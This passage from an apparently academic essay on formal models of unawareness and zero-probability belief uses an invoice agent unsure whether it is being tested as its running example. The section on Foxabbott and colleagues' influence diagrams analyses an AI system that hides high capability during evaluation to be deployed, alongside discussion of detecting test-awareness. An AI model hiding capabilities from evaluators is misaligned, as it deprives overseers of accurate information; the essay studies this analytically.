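Let s be the claim that the invoice needs a second signature. With p, s and t there are eight worlds and 256 events. Suppose the agent believes p, "if p then s" and Ω, but has not yet concluded that s. Only two worlds belong to all three believed events. In both, p and s are true, but the session is a test in only one of them. Sixty-four events contain both worlds, so the agent has 64 implicit beliefs in the broad sense. But if it is aware only of the sixteen events we can define using p and s, just eight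 of the 64 remain. These include s and "p and s", but not "the invoice is valid or this session is a test".

Most earlier models start with implicit belief and obtain explicit belief by filtering it. Elliott starts with explicit belief, which lets him ask what an agent could work out from the beliefs it actually has. He gives axioms for the resulting logic and proves that they yield exactly the sentences true at every world of every model that meets his four conditions. One of these axioms applies to narrow implicit belief. If the agent implicitly believes, in this narrow sense, both a claim and that the claim implies a second one, then it also implicitly believes the second, provided the agent is aware of that second claim.

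### The theorem for belief

The 1998 theorem still applies. If we replace knowledge with belief in its three conditions, the same proof shows that an agent that is unaware of anything does not believe the tautology. Elliott considers this bad enough even without necessitation or monotonicity. His other conditions make it worse, because they imply that an agent that is aware of anything believes the tautology. An agent that is unaware of one event must therefore be unaware of all of them, so the invoice agent at w1 would have to be unaware of p.

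To see which assumption to give up, Elliott divides KU introspection into two parts. The first is that an agent unaware of a claim does not believe it is unaware of that claim. This follows from AU introspection and the requirement that belief involves awareness. If the invoice agent is unaware of t, it is unaware of U(t), so it can't believe U(t). The second is that an agent *aware* of a claim does not believe it is unaware of that claim. This part doesn't follow from the other conditions, and the theorem needs it.

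Dekel and colleagues divide their condition in the same way. They compare the part about aware agents to "nondelusion", the usual assumption that whatever an agent knows is true. This part must hold for knowledge, because an agent that is aware of t cannot know the false claim that it is unaware of t. Elliott adds that the same holds for any attitude one can have only towards truths, and suggests that rational certainty may be one of these. But people often believe false things, and he sees no reason why their beliefs about their own awareness should be an exception.

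His example is a man called Iggy, who becomes an error theorist about everyday psychology after long discussions with leading philosophers and psychologists. Iggy now thinks that nobody is ever "aware of" or "believes" a proposition, because these terms belong to an outdated and inaccurate theory of the mind. He has thought hard about his position, so he is certainly aware of the claim that he does not believe everyday psychology to be accurate, but he firmly believes that he is not aware of it. According to Elliott, Iggy may have been misled by strong evidence or may have weighed weak evidence badly.

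Iggy thinks that the whole vocabulary of awareness is mistaken, so it may be unclear whether he really believes that he is unaware of the claim. Elliott answers that an error theorist rejects positive statements made in that vocabulary but may accept their negations, and that being unaware of something is simply not being aware of it. A less philosophical example avoids the question. Suppose the invoice agent reads in its instructions that it cannot form the thought that a session is a test. It has to form the thought to understand this, but it may still trust its instructions and believe them.

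KU introspection is therefore a poor condition on belief, and the case against it does not depend on whether the contents of beliefs are sets of worlds. Walker (2014), in *Unawareness with “possible” possible worlds*, also allows agents to have false beliefs about their awareness, but those beliefs are about whether they are aware of everything, not whether they are aware of a particular claim. We still have to show that giving up KU introspection is enough, since the other conditions might lead to triviality without it. The only sure way to rule this out is to produce a nontrivial model in which they all hold.

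### The three-world model

Elliott offers the following model, in which ω1 is the world of interest.

| World | The agent is aware of | The agent believes |
|---|---|---|
| ω1 | ∅, {ω1}, {ω2, ω3}, Ω | {ω2, ω3}, Ω |
| ω2 | ∅, Ω | Ω |
| ω3 | every event | Ω |

At ω1 the agent can tell ω1 from the other two worlds but can't tell those two apart. It is therefore unaware of {ω2}, though it is aware of other events and has beliefs. AU introspection holds. For example, the agent is aware of {ω2} only at ω3, so U({ω2}) is {ω1, ω2}, and it is also aware of {ω1, ω2} only at ω3. Necessitation holds too, because the agent believes Ω at every world.

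But plausibility fails, although Elliott claims to prove that it holds. The event {ω2} is not on the agent's belief list at any world. "The agent does not believe {ω2}" is therefore true at all three worlds, so it is the event Ω, which the agent believes at ω1. At ω1, then, the agent is unaware of {ω2} but believes that it does not believe {ω2}, which plausibility forbids.

For every event E, U(E) is ∅, {ω2} or {ω1, ω2}, and the agent believes none of these at any world. KU introspection therefore holds at every world, as do AU introspection and necessitation. Since the agent is unaware of some events, plausibility must fail by the theorem. Elliott meant to keep plausibility and give up only one of the other conditions, but the model satisfies that condition too.

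The printed proof goes wrong where Elliott tries to show something stronger than plausibility, namely that whenever the agent is aware of the event that it believes E, it is aware of E. To check this, he lists the events of the form B(E) as Ω and {ω1}, but he omits ∅. B(E) is ∅ for the six events in the model that the agent never believes. The agent is aware of ∅ at ω1, so the stronger condition requires it to be aware of all six events there, but it is unaware of four of them.

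Any repair has to avoid events like {ω2}. If the agent always believes the tautology and satisfies plausibility, it can be unaware of an event E only if it believes E at some world. If it believes E at no world, "the agent does not believe E" is true at every world, so it is the tautology and the agent believes it. Plausibility rules out that belief for an agent unaware of E.

### A model that works

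The following model is our own, not Elliott's. It shows that his conclusion is correct even though his proof is not. The worlds are the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, …. The invoice is valid in the even-numbered worlds, so p is the set of even numbers. The session is a test in the worlds whose number leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so t is {0, 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, …}.

| World | Invoice | Session | The agent is aware of | The agent believes |
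|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | valid | test | ∅, the evens, the odds, Ω | the evens, Ω |
| 1 | not valid | test | every event | every event containing 0 |
| 2 | valid | live | every event | every event containing 1 |
| 3 | not valid | live | every event | every event containing 2 |
| 4 | valid | test | every event | every event containing 3 |

The pattern continues, so at each world n above 0 the agent is aware of everything and believes it is in world n − 1.

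World 0 is the one we want to describe, where the invoice is valid and the session is a test. The agent believes p but is unaware of t, which contains some but not all of the even numbers and some but not all of the odd ones. It is also unaware of "p or t", and so does not believe it. Elliott's four conditions hold at every world.

To check the remaining conditions, call ∅, the evens, the odds and Ω the *simple* events. The agent is unaware of an event only at world 0, and only if the event isn't simple, so U(E) is {0} when E is not simple and ∅ when it is.

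*Necessitation.* Ω is on the belief list at world 0 and contains every number, so the agent believes it at every world.

*AU introspection.* The agent can be unaware of E only at world 0. If it is, then U(E) is {0}, which is not a simple event, so at world 0 the agent is also unaware of U(E).

*Plausibility.* Again we need only look at world 0 and an event E that is not simple. The agent doesn't believe E there, because E is not on the belief list. At other worlds it believes E if the previous world is in E, so B(E) is E with 1 added to each number. For t, this gives {1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, …}. B(E) never contains 0, and the only simple events without 0 are ∅ and the odds. But B(E) is ∅ only if E is ∅, and it is the odds only if E is the evens. Both ∅ and the evens are simple and E is not, so B(E) is not simple, and neither is its negation. So at world 0 the agent is unaware of the event that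 it does not believe E, and cannot believe that event.

*KU introspection* fails at world 1. The agent believes {0} there, and {0} is U(t). So it believes that it is unaware of the claim that the session is a test, though it is aware of every claim at that world.

The argument for plausibility also proves the stronger condition Elliott wanted, since it shows that at world 0 the agent is unaware of believing any event it is unaware of. His corresponding condition for awareness also holds, because if E is not simple, the agent is aware of E at every world except 0, and the set of those worlds is not a simple event.

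The agent is rational by the standards Elliott set for his own model. It never believes both an event and its negation, and it believes any consequence of its beliefs if it is aware of that consequence. In his terms, it has no narrow implicit beliefs beyond its explicit ones. Everything it believes at world 0 is also true, whereas in Elliott's model the agent's only substantial belief at ω1 was false.

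### What the escape costs

Some world must contain an agent that wrongly believes it is unaware of the test. Suppose the agent is unaware of t at some world. By AU introspection it is also unaware of U(t), so by plausibility it does not believe the event "the agent does not believe U(t)". The agent believes the tautology, so that event can't be the tautology, and there must be a world where the agent does believe U(t). At that world it is aware of U(t) and hence, by AU introspection, of t, so its belief that it is unaware of t is false.

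Our model needs a second state where KU introspection fails, which seems acceptable. Fritz and Lederman also needed one, but in theirs the agent *knew* that it was unaware of the test, which is impossible in our sense of "unaware". An agent that has misjudged its own abilities, like the one that trusts its instructions, is possible. The agent at world 0 does not have to consider world 1 possible, because it believes that the invoice is valid, which rules world 1 out.

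The model has a more serious drawback, which concerns what else the agent at world 1 believes. Whenever an agent is unaware of t, it is also unaware of U(t), and so does not believe U(t). An agent that believes U(t) and draws this consequence must believe that it does not believe U(t). If it also satisfied positive introspection for belief, meaning that whenever it believes something it believes that it does, it would also believe that it believes U(t), and its beliefs would be contradictory. So an agent can never believe that it is unaware of a specific claim if its beliefs are consistent, it draws every consequence it is aware of, and it satisfies positive introspection. KU introspection then holds for its beliefs, and the theorem applies again.

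The usual idealised models of belief make all three assumptions, so anyone who keeps them at every world can't use Elliott's solution. He would not regard this as a great loss, because he doubts introspection principles even as ideals for agents that are aware of everything. The result also fits what Board, Chung and Schipper found in the lattice, where KU introspection can fail once we drop the accuracy and introspection requirements.

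Two other strange features of the infinite model are accidental. At every world after 0 the agent is wrong about whether the invoice is valid, because neighbouring numbers are never both even or both odd. At world 0 it believes p but has no idea that it does, since B(p) is {0, 1, 3, 5, …}, which is not a simple event. We can remove both features by changing only the beliefs at worlds after 0. At each odd-numbered world, let the agent believe that it is in that world. At each even-numbered world n above 0, let it believe that it is in world n − 2. The agent is now right about the invoice at every world. B(p) now equals p, so at world 0 the agent believes that it believes the invoice is valid.

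Necessitation and AU introspection hold as before. Plausibility also holds, because when an event E is not simple, B(E) still does not contain 0 and is neither ∅ nor the odds. The agent's false belief about its own awareness now occurs at world 2, where positive introspection still fails, as it must.

The infinite number of worlds is harder to avoid. An agent with no idea of a test should not be able to single out a complete world, because a complete world settles whether the session is a test. At world 0 it should therefore be unaware of every event that contains just one world. As we saw, for each of these events there must then be some world where the agent believes it. That world can't be world 0, and if the agent's beliefs are consistent, it can't believe two of these events at the same world. Ten worlds would give us ten such events but only nine worlds where the agent could believe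 them. If there are infinitely many worlds, the agent can believe the event containing only world 0 at world 1, the event containing only world 1 at world 2, and so on.

This approach does not extend to knowledge. Suppose we add a knowledge operator to the infinite model. There is no world where the agent knows {0}, because it is unaware of {0} at world 0 and {0} is false at every other world. "The agent does not know {0}" is therefore the tautology. If the agent at world 0 knows the tautology, it knows that it doesn't know {0}, although it is unaware of {0}. Plausibility then fails for knowledge, whatever the agent believes at other worlds.

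The same agent can therefore satisfy plausibility for belief but violate it for knowledge. Elliott accepts this and, like Holliday, rejects plausibility for knowledge, for reasons that depend on treating the content of a belief as a set of worlds.

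## Treating unawareness as false belief or zero probability

An analyst who only wants to predict what the invoice agent will do may doubt that any of these models is needed. An agent with no idea of a test makes no allowance for one, and neither does an agent that is certain the work is live. If the two act alike, the analyst can model both with an ordinary state space, assigning probability zero to every state where the session is a test. Schipper (2012), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, quotes a referee who called it "folk wisdom" that unawareness is often "nothing but another name for 0-probability belief", but did not know whether this was true.

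### The case for zero probability

Li (2008), in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, explains why it is attractive to treat unawareness as zero probability, then argues against doing so. People can't take account of what happens in an event they are unaware of, and rational people don't care what happens in an event to which they give probability zero. Only people who give the event probability zero could bet on it, but they never would. Li adds that a model with zero probabilities could reproduce the behavioural results of every model of unawareness that existed at the time.

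Suppose the invoice agent can pay an invoice at once or query it first. In live work, paying at once scores 10 points and querying scores 6. In a test, the developers want to see whether the agent double-checks, so paying at once loses 20 points and querying still scores 6. If the agent gives the test probability q, it expects 10 − 30q points from paying at once, so it pays at once whenever q is below 2/15. An agent that gives the test probability zero and an unaware agent that thinks only of live work both expect 10 points from paying at once, and both do so. An observer who saw only their payments could not distinguish them.

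But an agent that is unaware of tests need not be assuming that all its work is live. Li gives the example of Bob, who considers a bet on rain without thinking of earthquakes. Bob may implicitly assume that there will be no earthquake, which Li calls partial unawareness. Or he may assume nothing about earthquakes, which Li calls pure unawareness. His probability for rain is then the one a fully aware Bob would give to rain with or without an earthquake. Pure unawareness cannot be represented by having Bob give an earthquake zero probability.

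The invoice agent could be purely unaware if it learned the value of paying at once from past sessions, a fifth of which were tests, without distinguishing the tests from the other sessions. It would then expect 10 − 6 = 4 points from paying at once, and would query the invoice instead. This agent acts as if it gave the test a probability of 0.2. A standard model can still predict its behaviour, but only by using a probability that the agent has never assigned to anything.

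### An agent that is wrong about the game

We can also model the tested agent as wrong about its situation. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, do this for an AI system under evaluation. MAIDs are multi-agent influence diagrams, graphs whose nodes stand for chance events, decisions and payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when making it. In an ordinary MAID, all the agents know the diagram, know that the others know it, and so on. Foxabbott and colleagues drop this assumption, so each agent can have its own diagram and its own beliefs about the other agents' diagrams.

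In their example, a human evaluates an AI system and then decides whether to deploy it. The system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The system knows its own capability and chooses whether to show high or low capability. The human is testing its honesty, but the system is certain that the test is for dangerous capabilities.

| | The real game | The game the AI believes in |
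|---|---|---|
| What the human observes | true capability and what the AI shows | only what the AI shows |
| Human's payoff for deploying | 1 if the AI was honest, −5 if not | 1 if capability is low, −5 if high |
| Human's payoff for not deploying | 0 | 0 |
| AI's payoff | 1 if deployed, −1 if not | 1 if deployed, −1 if not |

A diagram alone does not specify what the agents believe. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore combine each diagram with a probability distribution for each agent over all such combinations, which they call subjective MAIDs. The example needs only two:

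- S_H contains the real game. In it, the human is certain of S_H and the AI is certain of S_A.
- S_A contains the capability game. In it, both are certain of S_A.

The true situation is S_H. Because these two lines refer only to themselves or each other, they give the beliefs at every level. The AI is certain of S_A, in which the human is also certain of S_A. It therefore believes that the human believes this is a capability test, and that they both take this for granted. The human is certain of S_H, so the human knows about the AI's mistake.

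Game theorists usually assume that differences in belief come from differences in information. On this assumption, all the agents start with a common prior p over the possible situations, and each conditions it on what it has learned. For each agent, the prior must then equal the average of that agent's later beliefs, weighted by p. The AI gives S_H probability zero in both situations, so p(S_H) must also be zero. Foxabbott and colleagues conclude that the example has no common prior. Strictly, a prior that gives S_A probability 1 does satisfy their equation. But this prior rules out the situation the agents are actually in, and the human could not become certain of S_H by conditioning it on anything.

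Without a common prior, the usual solution, Nash equilibrium, becomes too permissive. In one equilibrium of this example, the AI always shows low capability, while the human deploys honest systems in the real game and would decide at random in the capability game. Deciding at random there does not lower the human's expected payoff, because the human is certain that the capability game is not the real one. The AI has no reason to change its policy either, because it cannot improve its chances against random choice. Yet the AI believes the human is playing the capability game, where deploying a system that always shows low capability has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, against 0 for rejecting it. The AI would therefore have to expect the human to act irrationally for no reason.

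Foxabbott and colleagues propose an alternative, the recursive best-response solution, which limits the agents to a finite number of levels of belief and works up from the lowest. They assume that the AI thinks the human expects it to be honest.

1. In the capability game, a human who expects honesty does best by deploying exactly those systems that show low capability.
2. The AI expects the human to do this, so it always shows low capability and expects the human to deploy it every time.
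3. The human foresees this and can see the true capability, and so deploys the AI only if its capability really is low.

A highly capable system therefore hides its ability and is rejected for dishonesty. The AI expects a payoff of 1 but gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. If it had known what the test was for, it could have got 1 by being honest.

The AI in this example is mistaken about its test, not unaware of it. It knows that the human is evaluating it, and it has a definite view about the purpose of the evaluation. Its beliefs are a distribution over a set that includes the true situation, but it gives that situation probability zero. Foxabbott and colleagues also give an equivalent formulation with game trees, in which they assume that every agent knows what each agent would believe in each state. An agent could not know this about states it could not think of.

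An analyst could use these diagrams for an AI that had never thought of honesty tests by reading the zero as the absence of a thought. The predicted behaviour would be the same as long as nothing happened outside the AI's own game. The recursive solution rules out such surprises with a condition called open-mindedness. If an agent can make some observation in a situation, it must give positive probability to at least one game where that observation can occur. If a user might ask about honesty but the AI is certain of a game where nobody can, the condition fails and the solution may not predict how the AI will respond.

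### Probabilities for a smaller vocabulary

The alternative is to give the unaware agent probabilities for other events but leave the probability of the test undefined. Heifetz and colleagues did this in later work on speculative trade, which added probabilities to their lattice of state spaces. An agent's beliefs are a probability measure on a single space of the lattice. An event has a probability for the agent only if it is expressible in that space; otherwise the probability is undefined.

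Suppose the invoice agent has not finished its checks and has only the space that mentions p. It gives probability 0.7 to x1, where the invoice is valid, and 0.3 to x2, where it is not. The developers, who can think about tests, give the four complete states w1 to w4 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. Their probabilities for w1 and w2 add up to the agent's 0.7 for x1, and those for w3 and w4 add up to its 0.3 for x2, so the agent and the developers agree about the invoice. The developers give the test a probability of 0.3, while the agent assigns it no probability, which is different from assigning it zero.

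*Probabilistic Unawareness* (Cozic, 2016) adapts Modica and Rustichini's 1999 model to construct a logic for a single agent of this kind. The logic has an operator for believing a claim at least to degree a, for each rational number a between 0 and 1. In ordinary probabilistic logic, every agent believes every claim at least to degree 0. Cozic replaces this axiom with a condition called minimality, under which an agent believes a claim at least to degree 0 if and only if it is aware of the claim. An agent that gives t probability zero therefore still believes t at least to degree 0, but an agent unaware of t does not.

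As in Modica and Rustichini's model, the agent has to treat equivalent claims alike only if they share a vocabulary. The agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to "the invoice is valid" but assigns no probability to the equivalent claim "the invoice is valid and this is a test, or the invoice is valid and this is not a test". Counterparts of plausibility, KU introspection and AU introspection hold for every degree of belief above zero. Cozic proves that the axioms yield exactly the sentences that hold in all the models.

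The case for Minimality depends on what we think degrees of belief are. Cozic finds it intuitive that having a degree of belief involves awareness if degrees of belief are judgements the agent makes. This is less intuitive on a purely behavioural view, where they are whatever causes the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent consciously grasps them. On this view, one can say that the purely unaware agent above believes to degree 0.2 that it is being tested, because it acts accordingly. The dispute about zero probability is therefore partly about what counts as a belief, and would be easier to settle if choices alone could distinguish the two agents.

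### A test based on choices

Schipper argues that a person's choices can distinguish unawareness of an event from belief that it has zero probability. In his example, a person buying a firm that may face a lawsuit chooses between three contracts. The buyer bears the cost of a lawsuit under the first contract, and the seller bears it under the second. The third is like the second, except that the buyer compensates the seller if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who gives the lawsuit probability zero is indifferent between the first two contracts but dislikes the third. A buyer who has missed the relevant clauses and has not thought of a lawsuit is indifferent between all three.

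To state the test exactly, let f, g and h be options, each of which assigns an outcome to every state in the lattice. For any event E, let f_E g be the option that gives the outcome of f wherever E holds and the outcome of g everywhere else. The notation f ~ g means that the agent is indifferent between f and g. Schipper proves the following, assuming that the agent maximises expected utility and cares only about the outcomes in its own space:

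- The agent is unaware of E if and only if f_E g ~ h_E g and f_¬E g ~ h_¬E g for all f, g and h.
- The agent gives E probability zero if and only if f_E g ~ h_E g for all f, g and h, but f_¬E g ~ h_¬E g fails for some of them.

So an unaware agent does not care how we change the outcomes where E holds or those where E is false. An agent that gives E probability zero does not care about changes where E holds, but does care about changes where E is false. Suppose we offer the invoice agent three scoring schemes and compare the scores that different agents expect.

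| Scheme | Unaware of the test | Test has probability 0 | Test has probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 points, less 10 in a test | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 100 points, less 10 in live work | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The unaware agent evaluates each scheme at x1 and x2, where neither deduction applies because neither "test" nor "live work" can be expressed. In a standard state space, an agent that ignored both changes to outcomes in E and changes to outcomes in ¬E would be indifferent between all options. E and ¬E together cover all the states, so we could turn any option f into any other option g by changing the outcomes in E and then those in ¬E, and the agent would be indifferent to each step.

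Li had already considered this asymmetry and thought it had little behavioural content. To find out how an agent ranks bets on an event, we have to mention the event, which makes the agent aware of it. Schipper avoids this problem by treating options as labels, such as "buy the firm", whose meaning depends on what the agent is aware of. He concedes that if an agent always reads the fine print and becomes aware of whatever it describes, choices reveal very little about unawareness.

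How serious this is depends on what "unaware" means. If the invoice agent knows what a test is but has not considered one, a scoring scheme that mentions tests will probably bring the idea to mind, and Li's objection succeeds. If the agent cannot form the thought at all, it may read the scheme and remain indifferent, unless the wording teaches it the idea. The scheme is therefore better at detecting that an agent lacks the concept of a test than that it has the concept but has not considered it.

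Developers can't avoid the problem by wording a bet without mentioning tests. Li describes an urn with red, black and white balls, and Alex, who is unaware of the red ones. Alex cannot bet against red, but he will bet that the ball is black or white, just as he would if he gave red probability zero. Likewise, if money reaches the supplier only in live work, an unaware invoice agent will bet confidently that the supplier will receive it. Anyone who knows how the tests work will mistake this for certainty that the session is not a test.

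Schipper also shows how a model that treats unawareness as zero probability can produce the same choices as his own. It puts all the states of the lattice into one space, keeps the agent's probabilities for the states it can think about, and gives every other state probability zero. For the invoice agent, x1 has probability 0.7, x2 has 0.3, and the other seven states have zero. Both t and "not t" then have probability zero, which is possible because neither event contains x1 or x2.

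Schipper calls this representation "impersonal" and gives several reasons for rejecting it. It uses zero both for events the agent is unaware of and for events it believes to be false, although the two conditions lead to different choices. We also need the lattice to recognise that one of the two null events is the negation of the other. And no agent could hold these probabilities as its own beliefs, because an agent that says "I give this probability zero because I am unaware of it" is already thinking about the event. The last objection is the strongest, but it will not persuade an analyst who only wants to predict choices.

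### "This is or is not a test"

Walker describes an investor, Donald, who buys shares in a bank, unaware of the possibility of a bank run. Someone tells him, "there will or will not be a bank run". In a standard Bayesian model this message changes nothing, because it is true in every state and so rules none out. But it gives Donald an idea he did not have, and he might reasonably sell his shares.

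The corresponding message for the invoice agent is "this is or is not a test". An agent that conditions on it keeps all its old probabilities, whether it had given the test probability zero or one half. The unaware agent now has to give the test a probability for the first time. If that probability is above 2/15, the agent will start querying invoices instead of paying them at once, although it has received no evidence about the session.

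A Bayesian can object that the agent learns from the fact that the message was sent as well as from its content, because people may be more likely to mention tests during tests. Suppose the agent gives the test a probability of 0.05 and thinks the message is five times as likely in a test as in live work. Its probability of a test then rises to 5/24, or about 0.21, and it too switches from paying to querying. The developers could remove this effect by including the message in every session and making sure the agent knows they do. If the agent still changed its behaviour, conditioning would not explain the change. But the message might have either given the agent a new idea or reminded it of something it already had the concepts to consider.

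This reply requires the agent to start with a positive probability for t. If t has probability zero, then so does "t and E" for any event E, so conditioning on an E of positive probability leaves t at zero. According to *Dynamic awareness and zero probability beliefs* (Quiggin, 2016), a Bayesian model that treats unawareness as zero or vanishingly small probability allows awareness to change only after the agent has observed such an improbable event. In such a model, the invoice agent could consider whether it was being tested only after observing that it was.

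Li shows that a modeller can avoid this too. The modeller combines the agent's old state space with its new one, gives the old space all the probability at first, and treats becoming aware as learning that the true state lies in the new space. This construction can reproduce any change in the agent's beliefs, because it doesn't connect the new probabilities to the old ones. It therefore doesn't predict what the agent will believe after hearing of tests.

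Theorists can connect beliefs before and after a change by requiring that the relative likelihood of two events stay the same whenever both have positive probability at both times. Li argues that this is right for ordinary information but not for growing awareness. Suppose the three colours in the urn are equally common, and Alex is unaware of red because he can't distinguish it from black. He gives black a probability of 2/3 and white 1/3. When he learns about red, the odds of black against white fall from 2:1 to 1:1. If he had known about red and given it probability zero, he would have thought black and white equally likely all along. The invoice agent could similarly count planted errors as the supplier's own, and would then have reason to think better of the supplier when it became aware of tests.

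Li notes that, as a practical consequence, people who expect to change their minds for bad reasons want to commit in advance, whereas people who expect to become aware of more want to keep their options open. An invoice agent that suspects it has overlooked something has a reason to delay a payment it can't reverse.

Models with awareness explain where the new possibilities come from but don't determine what the agent should believe about them. When the invoice agent becomes aware of tests, x1 splits into w1 and w2. Cozic rejects the rule of dividing x1's probability equally between the two, and leaves open whether rationality determines the new probabilities at all. Karni and Vierø's rule keeps the old odds between valid and invalid invoices but does not fix the probability of a test. Valenzuela-Stookey generalises their result so that discovering a new consequence can also eliminate states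 the agent had thought possible.

### When the simpler model is enough

A false-belief model fits the AI system in Foxabbott and colleagues' example, because the system has a mistaken view about its test. For an agent that really is unaware, the simpler model is enough to predict what it does in a single session with fixed options, where the subject of tests doesn't come up. We still have to choose the agent's probability of being tested carefully. Zero suits an agent that takes for granted that its work is live, but not one that learned its habits from a mixture of tests and live work.

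If a user might mention tests partway through the session, a small positive probability is usually a better stand-in for unawareness than zero, because evidence can raise it. The model will still be inaccurate if the agent reacts to the mere idea of a test, or if the idea changes how the agent interprets what it has already seen.

Unawareness and zero probability can also differ in which options the agent considers. Li points out that a model with zero probabilities has to include options the unaware agent has never thought of, and treat them as options it considered and found inferior. Suppose the agent can flag a session as a suspected test. An agent that is certain the work is live has no reason to flag it, but would do so if every flag earned a point, correct or not. An agent with no concept of a test would not think of flagging the session, even with that reward.

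The distinction matters most when developers want to know what the agent believed, for example to decide whether they deceived it. Of the two agents, only the one that assigned probability zero to being tested held a false belief about the test.

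## Is the content of a belief just a set of possibilities?

To say what the invoice agent believed about its session, we have to know when two claims count as the same object of belief. Elliott, Fritz and Lederman, and Holliday treat claims that are true in the same states as one claim, and each account has to drop or restrict one of the three 1998 conditions. The lattice and the regular lists of sentences satisfy all three, but only by distinguishing claims that are true in the same complete states. Most of the other disagreements between these authors follow from this disagreement about when claims are the same.

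### Awareness of a conjunction

Elliott's model does not assume that an agent aware of a conjunction is aware of both its parts, because of an argument he takes from Fritz and Lederman. If contents are sets of states, an agent aware of p is also aware of "p and not p", which is the same event as "t and not t" for any proposition t. The assumption would then make the agent aware of every proposition.

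The 1998 proof needed assumptions about what the agent knows, and needed them to hold in every state. This argument needs no assumptions about knowledge, and none that hold in every state. Fritz and Lederman's version assumes only that, at w1, if the agent is aware of a conjunction, it is aware of each part, and if it is aware of a claim's negation, it is aware of the claim. They avoided the 1998 theorem by limiting the axioms to the states a model is about, so that restriction does not block this argument.

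They reject the assumption about conjunctions instead. After his talk with Holmes, Inspector Gregory is attending to the possibility that the dog barked, but not to whether Holmes is smoking a pipe. So he does not seem to be attending to the claim that if Holmes is smoking, the dog barked. But "the dog barked" is true in the same states as "the dog barked, and if Holmes is smoking, the dog barked". If these are the same claim, the assumption implies that Gregory is attending to the conditional after all.

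The example generalizes, because whenever one event implies another, the first is the same set as the conjunction of the two. For example, p is the same set as "p and (p or t)". Applied to sets, the assumption therefore implies that an agent aware of an event is aware of everything the event implies, which is implausible. The problem arises because a set of states is the intersection of many different pairs of sets, whereas a conjunctive sentence has two definite parts.

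Those who favour finer contents reply that thoughts resemble sentences in this respect. It is hard to see how an agent could think that an invoice is valid and comes from a new supplier without being able to think that it is valid. They therefore keep the assumption that awareness of a claim requires awareness of its parts, and conclude that "p and not p" and "t and not t" are different claims, as the lattice treats them. Fritz and Lederman allow that the assumption may hold for one kind of awareness, the ability to process a sentence. Fagin and Halpern had noticed a possible exception even there, since a reader may see that a very long sentence has the form "A and not A" without being able to process A.

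### Claims that could not differ in truth

The view that contents are sets of possibilities takes more than one form, depending on what counts as a possibility. On what Elliott calls the metaphysical conception, a possibility is a way the world could have been. Two claims then have the same content if neither could have been true without the other, so "Water is H2O" has the same content as "H2O is H2O".

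Suppose the developers enter a 1 in a field of the session log during tests, and the agent can't interpret that field. The agent can still think, "this session has the feature that a 1 in that field actually marks", and that feature is being a test. If the description serves only to pick out the feature, the thought is true in exactly the worlds where the session is a test, so its content is t. (The thought that the field contains a 1 has a different content, because the developers could have forgotten to fill it in.) On the metaphysical view the agent is therefore aware of t, although it would not connect this thought with the question if asked whether it was being tested.

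Elliott points out that awareness is very easy to have on this view. Someone with a few general categories and a way of representing distances, directions and times can pick out almost anything that exists. They may never think most of the resulting thoughts, but awareness requires only the ability to think them. An agent that works with logs, file names and timestamps is at least as well equipped, so almost all such agents would count as aware of tests, even those that developers would most want to call unaware.

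AU introspection also becomes less certain. It requires any agent that is aware of being unaware of t to be aware of t. In Elliott's first example, an alien tells a man, in its own language, that he is unaware of the claim that skirnobs, a fruit on the alien's planet, are poisonous. The man understands none of this but knows that the alien has asserted something true. Similarly, suppose the invoice agent sees a developer's note, written in a code it can't read, stating that the agent is unaware of the claim that the session is a test. The agent knows that such notes are always accurate, so it can think, "the claim that note actually expresses is true". On the metaphysical view, it has just entertained the claim that it is unaware of t.

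This is a counterexample only if the agent has no way of entertaining t, and the method that let it have the first thought will usually let it entertain t too. The man can think that the fruit the alien mentioned is poisonous, or identify the fruit by the direction and distance of the planet. Similarly, the agent can think that the session is of the kind the note mentions. Elliott suspects that an agent could have too few concepts to do any of this, but he doesn't expect many humans to be like that.

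His other example is more direct. A brilliant neuroscientist can represent himself as being in a certain state, which happens to be the state of being aware that skirnobs are poisonous. Suppose likewise that the invoice agent can inspect a record of its own activations and think, "I am not in a state like that one", where that state is awareness of t. If what a thinker can entertain depends only on what goes on inside it, that state is a pattern of activation, and the agent can surely represent the pattern without representing tests. But most philosophers who favour the metaphysical view are externalists, who hold that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's connections with its surroundings. On their account, the state includes some connection with tests, and it is not obvious that the agent could represent it without representing tests in some way.

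A claim that the agent could not possibly entertain would make an easier counterexample. The statement that the agent is unaware of this claim would be true in every possible world. If content is just a set of worlds, that statement is the tautology, which the agent can entertain by thinking about invoices. David Lewis thought that most sets of worlds are impossible to entertain. In his view, a belief state is defined by its causal role, and there are far more sets of worlds than causal roles. Elliott is not convinced, because a being of unlimited complexity could have states with any number of roles, and because a role might belong to a whole system of beliefs and desires rather than to a single belief.

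Whether the invoice agent could have been aware of t depends on what we count as the same agent. If it would still be the same agent after retraining on documents about tests, it could have been aware of t. If it would not be the same agent with different weights, and no prompt could teach it the idea of a test, then it is necessarily unaware of t, and AU introspection fails on the metaphysical view.

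### Claims that reasoning cannot separate

On the epistemic conception, a possibility is a complete way things might be that reasoning alone can't rule out. Two claims have the same content if reasoning alone shows that they are equivalent. Reasoning without evidence can't show that water is H2O, so "water is H2O" and "H2O is H2O" differ in content on this view. Elliott, who has defended this conception elsewhere, prefers it for describing the information an agent could extract from its beliefs by thinking.

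He denies that it is a fine-grained view in disguise. On one version, the possibilities are the same worlds as before, and only the way we assess claims at them changes. We can treat a world as a hypothesis about how things actually are, or as a way things could have been, given how they actually are. Either way, contents are sets of worlds, and neither treatment uses more worlds than the other.

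On this view, the thought about the log field no longer has the content t, because the agent can't work out by reasoning alone what a 1 in that field means. Nor can it work out that the coded note is about its own unawareness, or that S is the state of being aware of t. So none of the examples gives the agent the thought that it is unaware of t, and none counts against AU introspection. Elliott thinks this is no accident, because a thought that reasoning alone could show to be equivalent to "I am unaware of the claim that this is a test" would have to draw on the same ideas, including the idea of a test.

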